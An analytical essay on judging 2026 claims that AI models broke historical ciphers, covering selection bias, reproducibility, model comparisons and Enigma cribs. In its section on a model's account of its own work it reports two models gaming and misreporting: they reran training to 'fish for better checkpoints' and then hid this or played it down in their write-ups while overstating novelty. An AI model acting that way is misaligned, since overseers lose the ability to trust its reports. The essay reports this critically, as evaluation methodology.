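RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on testing language models, adds that putting a success rate from a small sample into this formula gives a biased answer. If the true rate is 10 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65 percent. But someone who makes a single attempt will estimate the rate as either 0 or 100 percent, and the formula will then give the same figure for ten attempts. Averaged over many such testers, the estimate for ten attempts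 is only 10 percent.

The formula also applies when the attempts are on different ciphers. A model with a 2 percent chance on each of 50 ciphers also has a 64 percent chance of solving at least one. An agent that goes through a list and drops the ciphers it can't solve is making this kind of selection itself. That skill is useful to an archive that has hundreds of unread letters and wants to know which ones a model can read. But a success of this kind doesn't show how the model would do on a cipher that somebody else picked.

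Selection also happens across people. If 1,000 people each make one attempt with a 0.1 percent chance of success, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them succeeds. Anyone who succeeded would have no failures to report, and those who failed would probably post nothing. Such luck can't explain the whole wave of 2026, which produced dozens of solutions, but it could explain an individual success on an unusually hard cipher.

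To his credit, Jaff mentions his failures, writing that he had tried for months and that none of the other leading models he used produced a verified solution. He doesn't say how many attempts he made, on which ciphers, or whether he tried any of those models on the Distich. He also doesn't say how often he ran Fable 5.1, which readers would need to know to estimate its success rate.

Failed attempts are normal in this work and no cause for embarrassment. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to attack modern encryption schemes. The agents proposed large numbers of attacks. Almost none survived an exact test, but those that did broke eight published constructions. Each finding came with its code, control tests and a record of the run, so another researcher could repeat the work.

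The people who run a test also have opinions about what it will show. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that such evaluations leave researchers a lot of flexibility in design, execution and interpretation. Its researchers hold a well-known position in the debate over self-improving AI, and they want to include people who disagree with them in the core team of future studies. A cipher test could do the same by letting a sceptic choose the ciphers before the first run.

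### A model's account of its own work

An agent can also make many attempts within one run and report only the best. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found this when Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU hours to invent a new way of training language models. Sol achieved 15 percent of the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen, and Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

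The models' write-ups made the results look better than this. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Both acknowledged in the transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's left them out.

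Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. Fable 5.1, the model that Jaff used, similarly presented one change as its main novelty on the same task, although that change contributed little to the score.

A decipherment is easier to check than a training method, because anyone can apply the key. The Octastich summary also reports weak points, including the nine unread letters and the 44 inexact positions, which readers can check against the book. But they can't use the book to check the summary's statements about how the work was done. They would need the log to see, for instance, how thoroughly the model tried to explain the nine letters.

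A log might not show everything. The person who wrote the Jacobian post shared a successful run but complained that Anthropic hides the model's full reasoning. The prompts, tool calls and opened pages would still be enough to answer most questions about human help.

### What stands in the way of a re-run

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September, the day after Jaff's post, so readers without early access couldn't repeat the run when the news came out. The post still makes the run harder to repeat, because a model with web search can now find the answer.

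A fair re-run would need a collection of many old books that includes Urquhart's but has no page discussing the solution. Turning off web search doesn't restore the original conditions, because the model needs Urquhart's book, and giving it that book alone would be a strong hint.

Training data can cause the same problem with newer models. Owen and Bye also ran their task on models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the best score, but it had searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation, and Owen and Bye attributed most of its success to memorization. A future model that solves the Distich without web access may be reproducing the prayer from its training data.

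It can also be hard to tell which model did the work. Fable 5.1's safeguards can block tasks related to biology or computer security, and another model may then take over. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the company used Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as substitutes in its benchmarks. They helped with 23 of 267 tasks in one test of computer work and with 195 of 262 in another. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score on the second test from 22.9 to 10.7 percent.

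*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that these safeguards can also affect harmless tasks. In July, a filter was passing Fable 5's hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, and users thought that Fable 5 itself had become less capable. A request to break a cipher might set off a similar filter, even if the cipher is 370 years old. Jaff doesn't mention whether another model took over any part of his run, and anyone who repeats it could get a different mixture of models under the same name.

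Companies also change their models over time. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6 that new scores for older models may differ slightly from those it published before, because it keeps working on them. The card also gives results at several levels of reasoning effort, because performance depends on that setting. A re-run of an OpenAI model therefore needs the same version, effort level and prompt.

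Sometimes a model becomes unavailable. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release, to comply with American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. During the suspension, *36 Hours with Fable* provided a full transcript and the code from a large project. Many other people had used the model at work and couldn't share what they had done, so the online debate consisted largely of opinions that nobody could check. Such suspensions are rare, but companies also retire old models, and outsiders can't keep a copy of a model whose weights are private.

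Money is a much smaller obstacle. Vals AI lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. If 176,000 tokens is the full count, the Distich run cost between $1.76 and $8.80, and 50 runs would cost at most $440. The real bill could be higher, since agents often reread earlier text at each step. Even so, Jaff could probably have repeated the run many times before he published, while the answer was not yet online. Ten runs with the same prompt and an empty memory would have shown whether the model solves the Distich regularly or succeeded once by luck.

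### Whether a correct solution needs a prompt

The prompt doesn't affect whether a solution is correct. Olejnik and Naskrecki's method depends on this principle. They never treat a model's output as evidence, and they accept a result only after exact tests. Even a million unreported failures would barely weaken the evidence for the Distich.

A correct solution also gives the capability claim some support if nobody knew the plaintext beforehand, because it couldn't have been put in the prompt. An unsolved cipher is therefore a better test than a puzzle with a published answer, which a person can reveal without meaning to.

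But a person can give a model a useful hint without knowing the answer. In 2019 a reader of Schmeh's blog quoted Urquhart's remark about the number 32, and anyone who had seen that comment could have told a model to look at the petitions. There is no sign that Jaff did this, and the many solutions that other people obtained with AI in September make his account quite believable. But the claim that Fable 5.1 found the clue without help still depends on his account.

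## What the model had access to: the Enigma message of 1941

A model that gets no hints from a person can still get a lot of help from what it reads. The German Army Enigma message MVUEH, which GPT-6 Astra solved in September 2026, is a good case for studying this. Astra started from a website full of other people's solutions, could use the web, and wrote its own codebreaking software. Frode Weierud, an outside expert, has seen part of the log.

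Carter Leffer, a software developer at Bloomberg, ran the model. Weierud spells his surname Leffer on his page about the break but Leffen in a later comment. *开发者借助OpenAI GPT-6 Astra，破译83年前德军无线电密文* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, also uses Leffen.

The message dates from 10 July 1941, in the third week of the German invasion of the Soviet Union. The sender prepared it at 12:20, and the quartermaster of the SS Totenkopf Division received it at 17:30. In it, the sender asks for the route of march, gives Rosenow as their location and requests an immediate reply by radio.

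### The settings and the header

An Enigma operator started with the daily key, which everyone on the same network shared. It specified which three of the five wheels to use and in what order, which letters to connect on the plugboard, and how to set the ring on each wheel. The ring carries the letters of the alphabet, and turning it shifts them relative to the wheel's wiring. There were about 159 quintillion (2⁶⁷) possible daily keys.

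The operator also chose a new starting position for every message and had to tell the receiver what it was. MVUEH has the header GTA KCI. The sender turned the wheels to GTA, typed the chosen starting position, RWD, and got KCI. The sender then sent GTA and KCI openly, turned the wheels to RWD and encrypted the message itself. A receiver with the same daily key could set the wheels to GTA, type KCI and get RWD.

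The five letters MVUEH only identify the message and aren't encrypted, so some lists give its length as 87 letters and others as 82.

### How Astra found the key

According to Weierud, Leffer only asked Astra to see if it could break any of the unbroken Enigma messages on the Crypto Cellar Research website. *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* (Sullivan, Ostwald and Weierud, 2026) listed fourteen unbroken messages at the end of July, each with 20 to 167 encrypted letters.

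Astra chose MVUEH, although four of the others were longer and a longer text usually gives a codebreaker more to work with. Leffer's own account, *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message* (2026), gives the reasons: MVUEH had a header, it survived in two copies, and people had already solved related messages and recovered keys from around the same date.

IT之家 reports that the known keys for that day didn't fit and automated searches produced nothing useful. Astra then concentrated on the next message in the quartermaster's log, SIPVX, which Alex Shovkoplyas had solved in June 2017. Its plaintext contains the place name ROSENOW twice in a row. If the two messages were related, MVUEH might contain the same words, so Astra used ROSENOWROSENOW as a crib.

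A 14-letter crib can start at 69 places in an 82-letter message. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so the codebreaker can rule out any place where a letter of the crib lines up with the same letter in the message. On average, this leaves about 40 places.

To test them, Astra wrote an Enigma simulator and a software version of the Bombe, the machine that British codebreakers used to find Enigma settings during the war. A Bombe looks for contradictions. Suppose the crib has R where the ciphertext has K. For one setting of the wheels, the program guesses that the plugboard swaps R with A. It follows A through the wheels and gets T, so the plugboard must swap T with K. If K also appears opposite an O in the crib, the program can work out the partner of O, and so on. If a letter ends up with two different partners, the guess was wrong. If all 26 guesses for R fail, the program rejects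 that wheel setting without trying any complete plugboard.

ROSENOWROSENOW suits this method well. It has only six different letters, so the deductions repeatedly involve the same letters and quickly expose a contradiction.

The crib also makes the search small, so the hard part was finding one that was in the message. With 60 wheel orders, 17,576 positions and 40 places for the crib, there are about 42 million cases. A program that tests a million cases per second needs less than a minute, or perhaps ten minutes if it allows for the middle wheel turning at any point in the crib.

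The search found wheels II, V and III, from left to right, with rings H, M and F. These settings, with the plug connections the program had also found, turned the rest of the ciphertext into German.

### Why the solution is secure

At 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, a 67-bit key has a unicity distance of about 21 letters, and MVUEH has 82 letters. German radio messages are full of abbreviations and odd spellings, so their redundancy may be lower, but even at 1.6 bits per letter the unicity distance would be only 42 letters.

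The crib weakens this argument only slightly. Astra guessed 14 letters, but the machine settings produced the other 68, which alone are more than three times the unicity distance.

The header provides another check. With the recovered daily key, KCI becomes RWD, the rotor position at which the body of the message starts. Three letters would normally match by chance once in 17,576 tries, but the left ring has 26 settings that make no difference to the body, so a solver can choose whichever one fits the header. A wrong key would therefore pass this test about once in 676 tries. According to Leffer's account, the header was used to test the result, not to find it, so it is separate evidence.

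Leffer sent the break to Weierud on 15 September. Weierud writes that it was "immediately clear" that the key and plaintext were correct. He is well placed to judge, because he and his colleagues have worked on these messages for more than twenty years and almost all of those from 1941 have been read.

The plaintext is also nearly identical to that of SIPVX. Astra had read SIPVX and could have copied it, so the similarity alone would be weak evidence. But there are about 2³⁸⁵ possible 82-letter texts and only 2⁶⁷ daily keys, so for almost any text someone might choose, no Enigma key decrypts the message to it.

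Corrections to the ciphertext need more care because the solver is free to choose each one. The two surviving copies disagree in some places, and Weierud found that the published transcription had several errors.

The 82 letters provide about 262 bits of evidence, and the key uses 67. If the solver could change any ten letters to anything else, that would use another 87 bits and still leave more than 100. The changes probably use far fewer than 87 bits, because a solver who only chooses between the readings in two existing copies uses about one bit per letter.

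A misread letter also does little damage on Enigma. The wheels move in the same way whatever the operator types, so the error spoils only one letter of the plaintext. The corrections therefore can't have produced the German sentences around them. A missing letter is worse, because everything after it is out of step.

The plaintext still has mistakes, too. IT之家 mentions BTTE for *bitte*, "please", and WASCHBBSCH for the signature Waschbusch. A solver who adjusted letters until the text looked good would probably have fixed these first.

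### Why earlier attempts failed

Weierud gives several possible reasons why MVUEH resisted attempts to break it from 2005 onwards, including its unexpected key. Most messages from 10 July 1941 share a daily key with the wheel order V, I, II. SIPVX has the same wheel order but different plug connections and rings, and MVUEH has a different wheel order as well. Shovkoplyas's key therefore didn't help with MVUEH, even though the two messages have almost the same content.

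Keys sometimes differ because of the time of day. Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Keys* describes a message that arrived at one in the morning on 10 July but used the 9 July key, because the sender had prepared it at 23:13. That can't explain MVUEH, which dates from the middle of the day. Perhaps the operator set up the machine wrongly, the quartermaster's staff couldn't read the message, and the sender tried again with SIPVX.

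Transcription errors were another obstacle. The messages survive as handwriting on radio forms, and the people who typed them up sometimes had to guess. Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Messages* marks unreadable letters with dashes, but a misread letter looks like any other. An error inside a crib can make a Bombe reject the correct setting.

The third obstacle was a rare movement of the left wheel. The right wheel turns with every letter, the middle one usually once every 26 letters, and the left one about once every 650. The left wheel therefore has about a one in eight chance of turning during an 82-letter message.

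Weierud puts the left wheel's turn at the 72nd letter, which anyone can confirm from the published settings. Wheel III, on the right, starts at D and moves the middle wheel when it goes from V to W. This happens at letters 19, 45 and 71, taking the middle wheel from W to Z. The middle wheel, wheel V, then moves the left wheel when it goes from Z to A at letter 72. A program that keeps the left wheel still will turn the last eleven letters into gibberish, even if everything else is right.

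These problems most affect methods that work without a crib, because a language score based on 82 letters is unreliable even before errors and a wheel movement spoil some of them. Astra's crib avoided the wheel movement. The request for a reply and the signature follow the second ROSENOW and take up at least 25 letters, so the crib ends well before letter 72.

None of this explains why nobody solved the message with the same crib earlier. The plaintext of SIPVX had been known for nine years. Weierud describes trying the SIPVX key on MVUEH, but doesn't mention trying words from the SIPVX plaintext as cribs. Perhaps someone did try ROSENOWROSENOW and failed because of the faulty transcription, or perhaps nobody thought of it.

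### "Entirely on its own"

Weierud writes that "the most astonishing thing about this break" is that Astra did it "entirely on its own", and the headline in *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 85-year-old 1941 Enigma-coded message in two days* (Tyson, 2026) refers to "autonomous AI". These descriptions are probably true if they mean that nobody helped during the run, but clearly false if they mean that the model did all the work that led to the solution.

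The evidence that Astra solved the 1941 Enigma message without hints is better than the evidence for most announcements of 2026. Weierud describes what Leffer asked for, had some of the logs, and knows enough about Enigma to recognise a hint. If Leffer gave no directions beyond those Weierud describes, Astra solved the message unaided.

Other accounts divide the credit differently. IT之家 attributes the guess about ROSENOW to Leffer and his AI agent together, and *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message* uses "we" throughout. This wording may just be polite, but the crib was the decisive idea, so it matters whether Leffer suggested it, agreed to it or only read about it afterwards.

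Weierud couldn't fully settle this. In a comment of 22 September on Schneier's *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), he wrote that only Leffer had all the logs. On his own page, which he last updated on 19 September, he describes the analysis of the logs as still under way. His praise therefore rests on Leffer's description and the part of the logs that Weierud had seen.

As for the work that led to the solution, the run relied on at least these things:

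- **The plaintext of SIPVX.** Without Shovkoplyas's break in 2017, Astra would have had no particular reason to try ROSENOW.
- **The published ciphertexts.** Weierud and his colleagues received the first messages in 2001, broke one in 2003 and then spent years transcribing and solving the rest.
- **The second copy of MVUEH.** The division's supply command kept its own copies of outgoing messages, and researchers found them in the German federal archives, the Bundesarchiv, in July 2026.
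- **A note about the key.** The list of unbroken messages has a footnote saying that MVUEH is probably on a different key.
- **Published methods.** Crypto Cellar Research's *Breaking German Wehrmacht Ciphers* links to an article on attacking short Enigma messages and to a paper by Geoff Sullivan on breaking messages with a Bombe.
- **Web access and computing time.** Astra searched archives online and, according to IT之家, worked for about ten hours at the "Extra High" setting, with several experiments running in parallel.

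The message had gone unsolved for 21 years, but anyone who tried to break it before the summer of 2026 probably had only one transcription, which contained errors. Astra had two copies to compare, and started about six weeks after the website's owners added the new material.

Ten hours is also hard to interpret without knowing how many processors the search program used. Other AI attacks have needed far more computing. A commenter on Schneier's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) says two attacks that Claude found on modern schemes cost about $100,000 each, and one of them took a billion output tokens in three days. These problems were much harder than a single Enigma message, but they show that the cost of AI attacks can vary widely.

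Human codebreakers also use earlier work. Shovkoplyas deserves credit for SIPVX even though other people had transcribed it, and Astra deserves credit for the same reason. The list of what Astra had access to matters more for predicting what it can do next than for assigning credit. A message with a solved counterpart in the same log is an unusually favourable case, and success with it doesn't show that Astra could break a message of the same length without one.

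### The archive references

Weierud couldn't explain one part of the log, in which Astra reported that it had traced the messages to a private collection and found two relevant volumes in the Bundesarchiv, RS 3-3/20a and RS 3-3/63b. Both references are correct, but neither is on the Crypto Cellar website. Weierud had spent several weeks researching these files himself.

He thought Astra might have registered for a researcher account with the archive, though he wasn't sure whether the archive allows chatbots. In the log extract, however, Astra reported that it had inspected catalogue records, that the archive's viewer hadn't shown the scans, and that it hadn't found the original of the quartermaster's copy. If this is accurate, Astra simply found the references in a catalogue and never saw the documents. The private collection may just be where Weierud's team got its first messages.

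But this is the model's own account of its work, and it could be incomplete or wrong. The tool calls would show which pages it opened and whether it logged in anywhere. A commenter on Schneier's blog asked why this wasn't already clear from the logs, and Weierud replied that he didn't have them all.

Weierud doubts that the files mattered for the break, and he is probably right, because the crib came from SIPVX, which was on the Crypto Cellar website. The references still matter for the capability claim because they show that Astra went well beyond the website it had been given. Nobody can be sure what else it read without the full log.

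The same extract ends with a statement that the model hadn't sent any correspondence. This may mean that it could have written to the archive but didn't, or only that writing was a possible next step for Leffer. An agent that can write to archivists can get information that isn't online, so a description of its tools should include email and any accounts it can use.

### The message broken with Claude Opus 5

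Five days after Leffer contacted Weierud, another message from the same list was broken. FMNGI, from 31 July 1941, has 63 letters, made up of a five-letter identifying group and 58 encrypted letters. Weierud reported that the attack was inspired by the MVUEH break and succeeded with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

The crib this time was XHARTJENSTEINX, a signature very common in these messages, with an X on each side as punctuation. It has 14 letters, like ROSENOWROSENOW, and leaves 44 to test the key. That is about twice the unicity distance, so a key that turned all 44 into sensible German could be trusted, though the margin is smaller than for MVUEH.

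The two cribs required different kinds of insight. To find ROSENOWROSENOW, Astra had to connect MVUEH with one particular message. A frequent signature is a more obvious crib. Someone familiar with the traffic could suggest it for almost any message in the collection, and a program could find it by counting repeated phrases in the solved texts.

The human contribution also seems to have been larger. Kurfürst (2026), in *Kryptologové jsou v šoku. AI vyřešila zprávy z druhé světové války*, a Czech report based on TechCrunch, writes that Astra chose and broke its message by itself, while a person gave Claude more hints. This fits Weierud's statement that someone broke FMNGI "with the help of" Claude.

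How much Claude did depends mostly on whether the crib was one of the hints. If a person supplied both the message and XHARTJENSTEINX, Claude had to write or run a search program, which is useful but doesn't require much judgement about ciphers. If the person only said that a crib attack had worked on MVUEH, Claude still had to find a suitable phrase.

FMNGI had also gained a second copy from the July archive find. Both messages solved in September were therefore among those for which people had just improved the evidence. Two cases are too few to show that the new copies led to the solutions, but the copies are a plausible explanation for part of the timing.

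### How to divide the credit

The MVUEH break depended on Astra's judgement and programming, the conventional search that its program carried out, and earlier work by people. Because all three were necessary, nobody can assign each a percentage of the credit. The program needed a crib to search for, and the crib was only a guess until the program tested it. There might have been no crib without the solved message.

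It is possible, however, to take away one kind of help at a time and see how often the model still succeeds:

| Part of the work | Where it came from | Test that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | People who found, scanned and transcribed the forms | Give the model only the scans, or only the old transcription |
| Plaintext of SIPVX | Shovkoplyas, 2017 | Give it everything except the solved message |
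| Archive searches | Astra, with web access | Turn off the web and supply the Crypto Cellar pages as files |
| Choice of message and crib | Astra, according to Weierud | Turn off code and ask for a ranked list of cribs |
| Simulator and Bombe | Astra, using a known method | Supply a tested solver |
| Testing the settings | Ordinary code | Run the solver on a list of repeated phrases, with no AI model |

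The test without code can't require the model to recover the key, because no model will work through 42 million cases by writing them out. But a model can read the solved messages, notice the connection and propose ROSENOWROSENOW, so the test would separate having the idea from doing the computation.

Giving the model a solver tests its codebreaking separately from its programming. If it does much better with the solver, its main weakness was writing the software, and if it does no better, the main weakness was choosing the crib. Programming time also matters, because writing and debugging a Bombe may have used up a good part of Astra's ten hours.

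The last test in the table is the most important for judging whether the break needed a language model. Suppose someone collects the thousand most common repeated phrases from the solved messages of 1941 and tries each on MVUEH. At 42 million cases per phrase and a million cases per second, the full list would take about twelve hours on one processor, or several days if the search also allows for the middle wheel. If the list included ROSENOWROSENOW and the ciphertext under it was correct, the program would find the key without anyone knowing how the messages were related.

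In that case, the model would mainly have supplied initiative and labour, and existing methods could already have broken the message. Astra's work would still have value, because a person would have had to think of the experiment, write the program and deal with the uncertain letters, and nobody had done this successfully in the nine years after Shovkoplyas's break.

MVUEH is no longer a good test for new models, since its solution is online. A tester can easily create replacements by writing German radio messages in the style of 1941, encrypting them with random Enigma settings and adding a few copying errors. Some of the messages, but not all, can have a solved twin, as MVUEH did. The tester knows the answers, and the model can't find them on the web or in its training data.

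Suppose a model gets 40 such messages, 20 with solved twins and 20 without. It solves 16 of those with twins but only 2 of the others, and turning off the web makes no difference. The solved twins would then have helped most, and the archive searches would not have affected the success rate. If the model instead solved 15 of the 20 without twins, it would be a much stronger codebreaker than the MVUEH break alone can show. The tester should also run the solver without a model on the same 40 messages, to see how many of these successes need a model.

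Researchers can also test the earlier human work on MVUEH without AI, by running a Bombe with the crib ROSENOWROSENOW on the transcription that was online before July 2026. If this produces the correct settings, anyone could have broken the message from 2017 onwards by trying that crib, and Astra's contribution was to think of it. If it doesn't, Astra also needed a better ciphertext, and the people who found the second copy deserve part of the credit.

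## Comparing one model with another

Varying the help given to one model shows which kinds of help matter. To find out whether one model is better than another, a tester gives several models exactly the same help. None of the best-documented announcements of 2026 includes such a comparison. The closest is Jaff's statement, in his post about the Distich, that in months of trying, "no other frontier model I tried produced a verified solve".

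Jaff says that other frontier models might also solve the Distich, because the clue is so simple. He credits Claude Fable 5.1 with noticing how tractable this cipher was, and doesn't claim that it can solve ciphers its competitors can't.

Choosing a cipher and breaking it are different skills, so they need separate tests. A tester could give each model the same list of unsolved ciphers and see which cipher it picks. The tester could then give each model the Distich with Urquhart's book and see whether it finds the rule.

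### What an equal chance involves

Jaff's sentence would be evidence of a difference between models if they all had the same cipher, prompt, tools and budget, and enough runs. His post doesn't name the other models or their versions. The word "verified" also means that a model would count as having failed if it proposed a correct solution that nobody checked.

Giving every model the same prompt is difficult when the prompt refers to one of them. Jaff encouraged Fable 5.1 by telling it to read about Fable's greatest successes. He couldn't have given that prompt to any model before Fable existed, and a GPT model would have been reading about a competing model. A fairer prompt would describe the same achievements to every model or leave out the encouragement.

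Encouragement can make a large difference to a model's results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers using Claude Mythos Preview to attack a weakened version of AES, the most widely used modern cipher of its kind. In the first runs, the model gave up and reported that "there's nothing easy to find", and it would have counted as a failure if the researchers had stopped there. A researcher then told it that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. After that message and a few more like it, the model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones.

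The tools a model has also affect whether it can solve a cipher. According to the account Schneier quotes, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own Enigma simulator, so a model without a code interpreter would probably have failed on the same message, however well it understood Enigma.

A comparison should also count wrong solutions separately from attempts where the model reports failure. A commenter on Schneier's post about the Distich asked whether Claude's hallucination rate should be part of the record. It should, because a model that solves five of 20 ciphers and reports failure on the rest may be more useful to a historian than one that solves six and produces false plaintexts for the other 14.

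### How many runs are enough

Suppose five older models each try a cipher once and fail, and a new model tries it once and succeeds. If all six are equally good, the single success is equally likely to come from any of them. It would come from the new model one time in six, which is too often to rule out luck.

The order of attempts can make this much worse. Someone who tries each new model as it comes out, and stops at the first success, will always find that the newest model is the only one that succeeded, even if all the models are equally good. Jaff tried models for months and published when Fable 5.1 succeeded, so his comparison may have this problem.

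The failures are weak evidence too. A model that solves a cipher 95 percent of the time still fails one attempt in 20. If its success rate is p, the chance of five failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵, which falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

At 95 percent confidence, a model that has failed all five attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 45 percent.

Now suppose that an older model really solves the cipher in 10 percent of runs and a new one in 50 percent. This is a big difference, but a small test would usually miss it. The table shows how often a test would detect it, using Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two success rates in small samples, with the usual 5 percent limit:

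| Runs of each model | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 74% |
| 25 | 83% |

About 25 runs of each model would therefore be enough, which is affordable for a cipher like the Distich. Detecting a smaller difference, such as one between success rates of 40 and 50 percent, takes about 400 runs of each model.

A tester needs many different ciphers to learn which model is better at codebreaking, because even 400 runs on the Distich would only show which is better at solving the Distich.

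### Five models on the same 191 tasks

The best controlled comparison so far uses modern cryptography. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 encryption, signature and hashing schemes, most of them from American government competitions for new standards. Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. The other 142 had no known attack fast enough to use as a test, so the models also got three weakened versions of each.

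Each agent received the scheme's source code and had two hours to write a program that broke it. A separate program held the secret keys and tested the attack on new keys, so a model couldn't get credit for a success it had made up. Each model made two attempts at each task, and the task counted as broken if either attempt worked, which raises every model's score.

| Model | Broken, of 49 with a known practical attack | Broken in at least one version, of the other 142 |
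|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 |

Mythos 5's lead on the 49 easier schemes could be luck. At best, it broke everything that GPT-5.5 broke and five more. If two equally good models differed on five schemes, the same model would break all five about one time in 16. The lead on the other 142 schemes is much more convincing. Opus 4.8 is fourth on the easier schemes but second on the harder ones, so the ranking depends partly on the choice of schemes.

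The time limit mattered as much as the choice of model. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes instead of 42, a gain as large as its lead over GPT-5.5. On the harder schemes, it solved 57 more versions but failed on 12 that it had solved in two hours. Fluri and colleagues attribute these 12 failures to chance.

Which of two models looks better can depend on which version of a problem they are tested on. AIMer is a Korean signature scheme whose secret becomes easier to find as the attacker collects more data. Mythos 5 succeeded with two limited amounts of data but failed with unlimited data, while GPT-5.5 succeeded only with unlimited data. Mythos 5's failure on the easiest version doesn't mean the task was beyond it, because it could have ignored the extra data.

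Safeguards can also distort a comparison. Fluri and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the tasks. Recording the blocked runs as failures would have measured the safeguards rather than codebreaking ability. The absence of Fable 5 is unfortunate because it is the predecessor of the model that solved the Distich.

Three of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, whose model ranked first, and Opus 4.8 helped design many of the weakened versions. Automatic scoring leaves little room for favouritism in the results, but the choice of tasks and time limits could still suit some models better.

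These results only partly apply to historical ciphers, because the agents knew exactly how each scheme worked, while someone with an unread letter usually has to guess the method and the language. Some of the skills are the same, however. When the models failed on the 49 easier schemes, they had often found the right weakness but run out of time to write a working attack. An agent that guesses the right type of cipher for an old letter still has to write the search program.

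### Weak and outdated opponents

A new model looks more impressive when it is compared only with a weak one. Fluri and colleagues also ran several older or smaller Claude models on the 49 easier schemes. Haiku 4.5 broke none, Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, and the models from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 5 broke between 30 and 37. Mythos 5 broke 42, only five more than Sonnet 5. An announcement that compared Mythos 5 only with Haiku 4.5 would be accurate but would greatly exaggerate how unusual Mythos 5 is.

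Newer models aren't better at everything. Opus 4.8 broke more schemes than Opus 4.7, but on three schemes that Opus 4.7 had broken, it tried to do something harder than the task required and failed. A comparison using only one of those three would have favored the older model.

Antal, Pavuk and Zajac tested two models on encrypted postcards in a paper in the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology*. They compared GPT-5.2, in a mode that reasons at length before it answers, with GPT-4o, an outdated model without such a mode. On a postcard with twelve lines of numbers, GPT-4o made so many copying errors that it recovered only a few words. GPT-5.2 copied the numbers almost perfectly, identified the key and read the message.

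They chose GPT-4o to isolate the effect of reasoning, but the two models differ in many other ways, including their age and training. Comparing GPT-5.2 with its own faster mode would have isolated the effect better. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 was better than other models of its time, and they were working on a comparison with Claude and Gemini.

The two models didn't always get the same help. On a postcard written in pigpen, a cipher that replaces letters with pieces of a grid, GPT-5.2 got a follow-up message that pointed out its errors. For GPT-4o, Antal, Pavuk and Zajac describe a longer prompt but no such correction. They published links to 21 of the conversations, so readers can judge how much this mattered, but few of the 2026 announcements allow such a check.

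### What has changed since 2025

Old test results can also make current models look surprisingly good or bad. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization* (May 2025), Maskey, Zhu and Naseem encrypted 501 texts in nine ways, which gave 4,509 samples. They gave every model the same prompt and limited each answer to 1,536 tokens.

On the Caesar cipher, with each letter moved three places along the alphabet, Claude 3.5 recovered 98 percent of the texts exactly, GPT-4o recovered 66 percent, and Gemini recovered 3 percent. Claude 3.5 recovered 1 percent on Vigenère, which uses a keyword to change the shift from letter to letter, and none on Playfair. Maskey and colleagues concluded that models could decrypt only methods common in their training data and couldn't handle arbitrary substitutions.

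That conclusion is out of date. GPT-6 Astra has since deciphered the letter to Marmont, which uses 155 different signs for letters and words. Anthropic writes that in one year, language models went from failing on even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. This slightly understates what older models could do, since Claude 3.5 could already undo a Caesar shift, but the change is still very large.

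Models, tools and budgets all changed at the same time. The Distich run used more than a hundred times as many tokens as Maskey and colleagues allowed for an answer, although the model may have read some of those rather than written them. But the newer models are also much better, and tools and time alone can't explain the improvement. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, both from autumn 2025, could write and run programs in CryptanalysisBench, yet Haiku broke none of the 49 easier schemes and Sonnet broke only nine.

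Some papers from 2026 still reach pessimistic conclusions because of their set-up. In *Rashid* (2026), a model had to undo a simple substitution without knowing the original language. It consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. The paper concludes that language models are far from solving this task, but notes that the ciphers are secure within its own prompting set-up. An agent that can write a search program and try one language after another might do much better.

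### Why publication spoils a cipher as a test

Jaff's post put the answer online, so the Distich is no longer a fair test for a model with web access. The commenters on Schneier's post argued about Urquhart's book and AI in general, but none reported giving the cipher to another model. Nobody seems to have published a re-run of any of the 2026 solutions on a second model, with or without web access.

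Models trained before 31 August 2026 can still be tested fairly offline, with a collection of old books. These include the ones Jaff tried in the months before his post, if their developers still offer them. If each later model does better on the Distich, this could look like progress in codebreaking when more and more of them are only reproducing a prayer from their training data.

Telling a model not to use what it remembers doesn't solve the problem. Fluri and colleagues forbade their agents to search for known attacks and found no sign that any did. But Mythos 5 wrote of one scheme, "it was broken, known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles". Such an instruction may even lead a model to present a remembered attack as new.

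AIMer was a check on whether the models were recalling published attacks, because the best attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. No model reproduced that attack, but several found simpler ones, which is good evidence that they were deriving attacks themselves.

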